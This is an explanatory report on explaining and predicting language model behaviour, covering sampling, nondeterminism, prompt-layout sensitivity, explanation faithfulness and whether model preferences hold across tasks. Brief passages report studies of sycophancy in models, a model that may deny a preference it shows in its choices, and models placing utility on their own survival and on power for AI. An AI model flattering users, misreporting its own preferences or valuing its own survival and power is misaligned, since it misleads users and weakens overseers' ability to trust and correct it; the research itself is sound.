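# Interpretability and predictability of large language model behaviour across deployment contexts

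## What does it mean to explain or predict a language model's behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which organisations now use in recruitment, education, healthcare and public administration. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it to follow instructions and give the sort of answers people prefer. Its answers come from billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts little by little, not from rules someone wrote for each answer.

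People have two questions about any language model they use: why did it give that answer, and what will it do next time? Interpretability, which many researchers also call explainability, is the study of the first question. Predictability is the extent to which someone can answer the second. Someone who can answer one of these questions often can't answer the other.

### From text to probabilities

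The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token in Anthropic's Claude models averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at every step it computes a score for each one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the resulting probabilities with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

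One formula turns scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature, then

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly everything; a high temperature narrows them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the case of a customer-support program with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (They let a single token stand for a whole move, to keep the arithmetic small.)

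| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Each move has the same score in every column. Only the temperature differs, yet the chance of a denial rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13.

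A program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so most systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to its probability. Each sampled token becomes part of the input to every later step, so one unusual word early on can change the rest of the answer.

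The randomness comes from the draw. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the network's own computation is deterministic under controlled conditions, so the same weights, text and numerical set-up give the same scores. Even the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can therefore, in principle, reproduce an answer exactly.

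Customers of a commercial service mostly cannot ensure that the same input always produces the same output. The provider processes many requests together, and the make-up of each batch can affect the low-level arithmetic enough to change the probabilities slightly before sampling. Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0. Customers also cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's release notes, trying to change it on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 returns an error, and the programming site Real Python reports the same restriction on Claude models released after Opus 4.6.

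### Behaviour as a distribution

If a model's answer is a random draw from a distribution of possible answers, one answer is weak evidence about the model. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes studying the whole distribution. The researchers fix the model, the prompt (the text a model receives and responds to) and the settings, run the task N times with no memory carried over between runs, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. If group i contains n_i answers, its estimated probability is n_i/N. The failure rate is the total share of answers that someone has marked as unacceptable. The method needs only the outputs, so it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

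A model's behaviour, on this view, is a probability distribution over outputs, conditional on the circumstances:

P(output | model, prompt, deployment context, sampling settings)

The bar means "given". The deployment context is everything around a request that can shape the answer. Changing anything to the right of the bar may change the distribution, sometimes even when the new wording means the same thing.

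Two different answers to the same request therefore don't show that the circumstances made the difference, because chance alone may explain it. The proper comparison is between the distributions of possible answers. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible answers. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the customer-support example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moves the distribution by about 0.23.

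Counting answers over a modest number of runs can easily miss rare failures. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Grouping the answers also takes judgement, such as deciding whether "no" and "probably not" count as the same answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat the grouping as a part of the measurement that needs checking like any other.

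### The model and the system around it

People who use a chatbot rarely deal with a language model alone. They use an LLM-based system, which includes the model and the instructions, data sources, tools and interface built around it. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) insist on this distinction because each layer brings its own problems. A model may have memorised someone's phone number from its training text, for example. Examining the model alone would miss problems that arise elsewhere in the system, such as a memory feature that builds a lasting profile of each user.

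In a system that handles refund disputes, which is Hydari and Iqbal's running example, the deployment context might contain the following:

- the task, here to settle the dispute
- standing instructions from the operator, such as when to pass a case to a human
- the earlier conversation with this customer
- retrieved documents, for instance the refund policy and the account history
- memory of the customer's previous visits
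- tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and issuing credit
- other agents, such as a second model that reviews proposed refunds

Much of a model's input never appears on the user's screen. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions, comes before whatever the user types and can be long. Jurafsky and Martin put Claude Opus 4's at 1,700 words.

Tools make the context matter more, because the system executes the model's output as a command and feeds the result into the next round. If one sampled output leads to an order lookup and another to an escalation, the two runs continue with different information and may never converge. Even with a fixed seed, a web page or database record can change overnight, so the model may well receive different inputs when a customer types the same sentence on Monday and on Tuesday.

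### What makes an explanation a good one

An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output, in terms a person can follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three common forms. A highlight explanation marks the input words that most influenced the output. A natural language explanation gives a reason in ordinary prose. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Sun describes all three as potentially imprecise approximations of what happens inside the model.

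Every explanation leaves things out, so it can be good in one respect and poor in another. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, faithful or not. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for the forecast. The worst case may be a convincing reason when the program actually relied on something else. The judge cannot detect this by reading the reason more carefully, because anyone who understood the program well enough to check the reason would not have needed it.

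An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, rely on the answers that came with them, and make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

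Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an approximation loses information by definition. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, and Sun still lists the design of reliable tests among the field's challenges.

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's answers to new, related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes about penguins as well. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, as well as being false about birds. The paper measures simulatability with a score called precision, which is the share of related questions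 on which the model gives the answer its explanation implies, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

The relation between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled than the definitions suggest. Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability. As Chen and colleagues observe, a complete print-out of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no human reader could use it to predict an answer. They also class simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, as does *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). This works if "faithful" means only that some predictor could recover the model's outputs from the explanation, but not if it means that the explanation gives the actual cause of those outputs. Inferring the cause from successful prediction requires assuming that models which make the same predictions also reason in the same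 way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those behind existing tests, without judging whether it holds. There is reason to doubt it, since two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps.

### Explaining without predicting, and predicting without explaining

A language model's output can be hard to predict even when its causes are fully known. If a small model runs on a laptop with its weights, code and random seed open to inspection, anyone can follow each multiplication, and chance plays no part. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations just 20 tokens long, and the practical way to find out which one will appear is to run the model. The arithmetic is the entire cause of the output, but it is a poor explanation for a human reader.

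Suppose an insurer uses a system to sort incoming letters into urgent and routine. Staff have checked 5,000 of its decisions and found 150 mistakes, a rate of 3 per cent. As long as the letters and the system stay the same, the insurer can forecast fairly closely how many mistakes to expect next month and hire enough people to deal with them, even though nobody there can explain why the system missorted those 150 letters.

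Prediction is useful even without an explanation, and some researchers would put it first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. On this account, the aim is usually to forecast a measurable result, such as whether an answer will be correct or safe, rather than the exact output.

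An average is a weak forecast, however. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all have an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy the day is, so passengers who know this can decide when to stay at home. Two of the others show no simple pattern. Likewise, the insurer cannot tell from its 3 per cent figure which letters to check. That figure may also no longer hold if the insurer redesigns its claim form or switches to a newer model. Without some idea of why the mistakes happen, nobody can tell a harmless change from a serious one, so a faithful explanation would help with prediction here.

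Prediction and explanation both matter to an organisation that uses a model on personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is responsible for what happens to the data. A controller needs predictions before it begins, because it must weigh the risks to people to meet the law's tests. It needs explanations later, when someone asks why the system produced a particular statement about them. Barberá and Popa-Fabre warn that probabilistic outputs make it hard to guarantee people's rights to explanation, objection and correction. They cite a German journalist whom a chatbot linked to crimes he had only reported on, because his name appeared so often in articles about the trials. The chatbot's error rate would have been little use to him, but its provider would have needed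 to know more than the cause of his case to estimate how many other court reporters were in the same position.

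## How much do answers change with wording, format and chance?

Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to sort tenants' complaints. On Monday the chatbot marks a complaint about damp as urgent, and on Tuesday it marks the same complaint as routine. Nobody has changed what the request means, but at least four other things may have changed:

- the random draw that picks each token
- rounding in the arithmetic behind the scores, which can differ between runs even at temperature 0
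- the model, if the provider has replaced it with a new version
- the wording or layout of the prompt, if someone has edited the template around the complaint

Each cause of variation needs its own remedy. A fixed seed makes the random draw repeatable, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that removing rounding differences requires changes to the software that runs the model. Neither measure helps if the provider has switched models or a colleague has tidied the prompt template.

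### Near-ties

Small disturbances matter most when a model is close to undecided. Take a model with only two possible answers, A with a score of 2.0 and B with a score of 1.9, at a temperature of 1. With two answers, only the difference between the scores counts:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.0 − 1.9))) ≈ 0.52

B therefore has a probability of about 0.48. If an extra comma in the prompt shifts the difference by 0.2 in B's favour, B leads by 0.1 and the two probabilities swap.

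How much of this a user notices depends on how the program picks its tokens. With sampling, A now comes up about 48 times in 100 instead of 52, a difference that would take a great many runs to spot. With greedy decoding, the program always answered A before the comma was added and now always answers B. People often set the temperature to 0 to make a system steadier. This steadies the answers to one fixed prompt, but it also means that a tiny shift near a tie can reverse the answer every time.

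The same shift barely changes the probabilities when the model strongly favours one answer. If the scores are 4.0 and 1.0, A has a probability of 95 per cent, and lowering its score by 0.2 reduces that to 94 per cent. A reversed answer can therefore mean that the two answers were almost equally likely beforehand, rather than that the comma had a large effect.

### Different answers at temperature 0

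Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces varying answers at temperature 0 mainly to changes in batch size. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The article shows that a popular explanation is mostly wrong, namely that answers vary because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, do many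 sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true.

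When the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. It also describes a second approach that enforces repeatable results only for the requests that need them, so it slows only part of the traffic.

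Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The worst affected was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of thought. Its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at such length, the figure was under 2. (The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model's figure was about 1 point.)

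In one run they recorded, the leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75 per cent and "have" at 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" stood at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64 per cent. Rounding had reduced a difference in scores of about 0.12 to almost nothing, which was enough to change the word. Long chains of thought give near-ties more chances to occur and leave more text afterwards in which the runs can diverge. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed almost all the variation on the competition problems, but took more memory and computing time.

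Most research on rounding has compared finished texts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) instead looks at token probabilities, including at temperatures above 0, where rounding changes the probabilities before the random draw.

### New versions of a model

When a provider replaces a model, a prompt that suited the old version may not suit the new one. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, gave several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same content in four layouts: plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and the data formats YAML and JSON. On a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 did best with JSON, at 59.7 per cent, and worst with Markdown, at 50.0 per cent. For a later version of GPT-4 the order was reversed, from 81.2 per cent with Markdown down to 73.9 per cent with JSON.

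Versions of a model with nearly the same name can also differ in how much the prompt's format affects them. On a programming test, one version of GPT-4 scored 76 per cent when the prompt was in plain text and 22 per cent when it was in JSON, while the next version scored between 83 and 87 per cent in every format.

These comparisons between named versions indicate how much could change if a provider swapped versions without changing the product name, but they don't measure the effects of actual unannounced updates.

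### Spread, and how large it used to be

The usual measure of prompt sensitivity, meaning how much outputs change when someone alters a prompt but not its meaning, is the spread. It is the gap between a model's best and worst score on one task across equivalent prompts:

spread = max_i m(p_i) − min_i m(p_i)

Here m(p_i) is the score, usually accuracy, with prompt p_i. If a model gets 81 per cent of answers right with its best layout and 74 per cent with its worst, the spread is 7 percentage points.

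Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure called spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts of the same prompt, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing only separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instructions and solved examples the same. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, adding a space after the punctuation in "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 7.6 to 63.8 per cent. On another, changing two labels from capitals to lower case raised it from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent.

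Those models are now very old, and the 76-point figure is only of historical interest. Two of the other findings bear more directly on predictability. The researchers took chains of three layouts, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. It did so in about 33 per cent of the chains, the same share that shuffling the three layouts at random would give, so the effect of one edit was little guide to the effect of the next. Layouts could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14 per cent chance that the loser would win by at least 2 points in a different one.

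Spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so trying more layouts can raise it but not lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. Chance also adds to spread. If ten scores differ only through random variation, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will still beat the worst by about 3 points on average. Anyone who measures spread should therefore also run one unchanged prompt the same number of times, to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

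### Newer models and attempted remedies

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, August 2025) compared five methods of making models less sensitive to layout. It used eight small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, 52 tasks and ten layouts, with 1,000 examples from each task. It also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two of the leading models of the time, on ten of the tasks. The last column gives the results of putting each question in several layouts and taking the most common answer.

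| Model | Accuracy | Average spread, one layout at a time | Average spread, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The large models were far less sensitive to layout, although on single tasks their spread still reached 8 to 10 points. DeepSeek V3 was right more often than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive to layout, so the more accurate model was not always the steadier one. Newer models have replaced both, and sensitivity may have fallen further. All the tasks had a short list of permitted answers, so the results are weak evidence about how layout affects letters, summaries or multi-step work.

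Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task and barely changed accuracy. The researchers also tried averaging on the small models, taking the mean probability of each answer across layouts. This reduced the spread significantly on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy. A single bad layout can make averaging choose the wrong answer even when most layouts favour the right one. Suppose three layouts give the right answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, and there is only one wrong answer. The right answer's mean is about 0.42, so averaging picks the wrong answer, whereas voting picks the right one by two to one. Both methods multiply the computation needed, because the model has to answer every question several times. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most layouts.

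Batch calibration was the best method for the small models, reducing the spread on six of the eight and also raising accuracy. It measures how strongly a model favours each label across a batch of cases and subtracts that bias from each answer. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common. When the researchers made one label correct in 90 per cent of cases, batch calibration degraded more than any other method. An insurer whose incoming letters are nearly all routine would face the same imbalance. Further training on examples in varied layouts made the models much more accurate but reduced the spread on only one of the eight.

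Sensitivity to layout also depends on how a test obtains the model's answer. Some tests take the permitted answer with the highest probability, while others let the model write its answer token by token, as chatbots do. Every small model was more sensitive to layout when it wrote its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations across layouts came to 32 points with written answers and 3 points with the probability method. Published scores based on probabilities may therefore understate how much a model's performance varies for its users.

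### Why equivalent prompts end up far apart inside a model

Measuring the spread doesn't explain it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account that starts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. A model computes them in a series of stages called layers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of activations that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let y be the right answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives

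log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g records how quickly the log probability of the answer changes as each activation changes. By a standard inequality, the size of the right-hand side can't exceed the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

So similar answers are guaranteed if either the output hardly responds to changes in the activations or the model brings equivalent prompts close together. If the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the prompts are 2 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, or roughly 10 per cent of the probability. At a distance of 70 units, the limit is 3.5, which allows the probability to change by a factor of 33.

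Liu and Chu first trained an image classifier and found that most of its stages moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They then ran 12 equivalent templates through 11 language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In these models, the distance between prompts mostly grew from layer to layer, and in Llama 3.2 3B it rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit on the difference from rising too. Typing errors usually pushed prompts furthest apart, followed by changes in spacing or punctuation, then synonyms. Typing errors probably have the largest effect because a misspelt word breaks up into different tokens.

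Sclar and colleagues had already seen signs of this separation. They trained a classifier on the last-layer activations of LLaMA-2-7B to identify which of ten layouts a prompt used, and it was right at least 98 per cent of the time.

To test whether the distance matters, Liu and Chu copied the activations from one prompt's run into the run of an equivalent prompt, then let the model continue. On one set of science questions, the log probability that Qwen1.5-4B gave to the right answer differed between equivalent prompts by 2.49 on average, or a factor of 12 in probability. Copying the activations a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The same pattern held for all 11 models.

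This is good evidence that the differences between prompts travel through the activations that Liu and Chu measured. It is weaker evidence for the rest of their account, for several reasons:

- A high limit permits a large change in the answer without causing one. If the activations move in a direction to which the output doesn't respond, the distance can be huge and the answer can stay the same.
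- The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 isn't obviously small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.
- The comparison with the image classifier is uneven. For the classifier, they scaled every list of numbers to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled numbers, and it could grow partly because the numbers themselves get larger from layer to layer.
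- Copying activations at a late layer leaves little computation in which the two runs can diverge again, so some of the improvement with depth would appear under almost any theory.

They also consider only the next token, not whole answers, and their models are very small by current standards. The account does not fully explain why models still treat equivalent prompts differently after training. One plausible reason is that a language model learns to predict the next token, which depends on the exact wording of the text before it as well as its meaning. A model that ignored the difference between a formal and a casual question would be worse at continuing either.

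### Rewording tests of honesty and flattery

The experiments so far mostly measure how often models answer correctly. Developers also run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In mid-2026 a small team spent five days checking whether rewording changes the results of three such tests, which measure honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The team tried 26 rewordings, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone, on 14 models and used other language models to score the answers.

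Most rewordings had no consistent effect. The team found no overall sign that typing errors mattered less than changes of tone, or that more capable models were steadier, though it had expected both. The exception was hypothetical framing, which increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models. Hypothetical framing arguably changes the question itself, so this may not be pure prompt sensitivity. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did, although the direction varied between models. On the other two tests, the difference between rewording and repetition was less clear.

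The evidence is thin, because each test used only two or three original prompts and ran each rewording four times. But it suggests that a single wording is a poor basis for calling a model honest or sycophantic, and that nobody can yet predict which rewordings will change a model's answers. Whether a model behaves the same way when the task changes is a separate question.

### Are people just as brittle?

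Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on a question's wording. If human reviewers were as sensitive to wording as models are, prompt sensitivity would hardly count against using a model in their place. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested whether they are by varying the instructions in the same ways for people and for five open models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it. Ten people judged each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times per text.

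The researchers measured how far each change to the instructions shifted the distribution of answers, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Groups of ten differ a good deal by chance, so the higher average may not mean that people are more brittle. Even a trivial change of conjunction gave a figure of about 0.3 for people, though the effect was not statistically significant.

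Comparing the effects of different changes is more informative. On the offensiveness task, the human figures lay between 0.29 and 0.35 for every change. Mistral-7B's figures ranged from 0.05 for the change of conjunction to 0.57 for a finer set of labels. Typing errors in the labels moved Falcon3-7B by 0.51 but had no significant effect on people. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, moved by only 0.09.

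Changes to the instructions also had a significant effect on people's answers in 8 of 18 comparisons with the original instructions. These included reversed labels on one task and misspelt labels on the other. New sets of labels changed the answers of both people and models, which is reasonable, since someone given different words to choose from may well choose differently. Asking for careful answers changed people's judgements of emotion but hardly affected the models.

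The objection is partly right. Some of what looks like a defect in models is ordinary sensitivity to a changed question, so comparing a model with an imaginary, perfectly consistent reviewer is unfair. But several of the models' answers also changed a lot in response to details that people mostly ignored. Models' errors can also be more uniform. Ten reviewers have different habits, which partly cancel out, but when an organisation puts every complaint through one template, the same quirk affects every tenant.

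## Do a model's preferences and habits hold from one task to another?

A charity might check how a chatbot ranks grant applications, find the rankings fair, and then use it to write newsletters and answer donors' letters. The test helps predict how the chatbot will handle those other tasks only if the model has stable dispositions, meaning tendencies that persist when the task changes.

Researchers disagree about whether models have preferences. Much of the evidence comes from forced choices, in which a model must pick A or B thousands of times and researchers look for a pattern. "Preference" in this work means a tendency to choose one thing over another, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

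### The case for a stable value system

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

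P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the means are 1.4 apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would fit them well. For these models the fit improved with scale, and cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1 per cent in the largest. The utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o's case, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

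The rankings held when the question was translated into seven languages, reworded, given typing errors or new option labels, or preceded by unrelated software logs. But the task was the same each time, as the model was only asked which outcome it preferred.

### The same choices in five settings

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video diary script, and a "neutral" setting with only the question. In the first four, one line named the writing task and another told the model to reason within it before choosing. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

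The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two were measurable (democracy and life expectancy). Across 300 comparisons, covering every pair of contexts for each model and trait, the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 per cent. On that model, paraphrasing produced significant differences in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

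A statistically significant difference can still be small. The gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries changed by 1.9 places between contexts on the subjective traits, but by only 0.4 on the measurable ones. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards the South in the video script and further towards the North in the neutral setting. An auditor who uses only bare questions would therefore see more bias towards the North than the models show elsewhere.

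The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues. The overall order changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Individual outcomes moved more, especially those involving animals and human lives.

| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank, out of 50 | Comparisons with a significant change |
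|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The AI's own survival and values | 2.7 places | 22% |
| Power and resources for AI | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 places | 7% |

Some of these small changes matter. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

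The trade-offs between outcomes changed more across contexts than their ranking did. For example, in a news article a model might assign a utility of 4 to saving a life and 2 to receiving $1 million, but in a Reddit post assign them 4 and 0.8. The order is the same, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. Trhlik and colleagues calculated this ratio for every pair of outcomes in all five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

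Chance inflates the 2.47 figure, just as it inflates spread, and a ratio becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The figure also differs from the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues calculated, which is the number of units of one thing that a model treats as equal to a given number of another. They found that utility grows with the logarithm of quantity, so doubling a ratio of utilities need not double the number of lives or dollars. The trade-offs clearly depend on context, but 2.47 is a poor guide to how much they would change in lives or dollars.

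It is also unclear what changed inside the models. They may be guessing what suits a Reddit post, much as a ghostwriter with firm opinions would write differently for a tabloid and for a school. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. The results don't rule out more stable values underneath, but anyone who needs to predict the output faces the same problem either way.

### Beliefs and attitudes to risk that carry over

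In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found much more consistency. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to elicit a probability and others to elicit a decision.

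They assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and α_j helps set how strong the belief must be. The test was to infer z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest. If the answers contradicted one another, no single number could do this.

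For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and applied it to the third. The strongest models also decided consistently when the same problem was framed in different ways. Anyone maximising the expected score would make the same decisions whether told "act if the probability is above 33 per cent", "a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm" or "this bet wins two points or loses one". Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was framed as a bet.

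Beliefs still varied between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models' attitudes to risk by having them steer a drone through hidden winds, assess emergency patients and invest money. The models rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. Comparing the ratings with the decisions separates a model that underestimates a risk from one that recognises it and takes it anyway.

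Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the agreement. If the rankings were random, the probability that at least five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. This figure accounts for choosing which model to exclude after seeing the results.

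Grok 4 is a bigger problem for prediction, because an operator who had tested it only on patients and investments would have wrongly expected it to fly the drone cautiously. Even for the other models, only the order carried over between tasks. The level of danger at which they became cautious varied by task, as did how sharply they responded to rising danger. The drone result is also harder to interpret, because the models rated the danger after the flight, when they already knew how it had gone.

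### Do the findings conflict?

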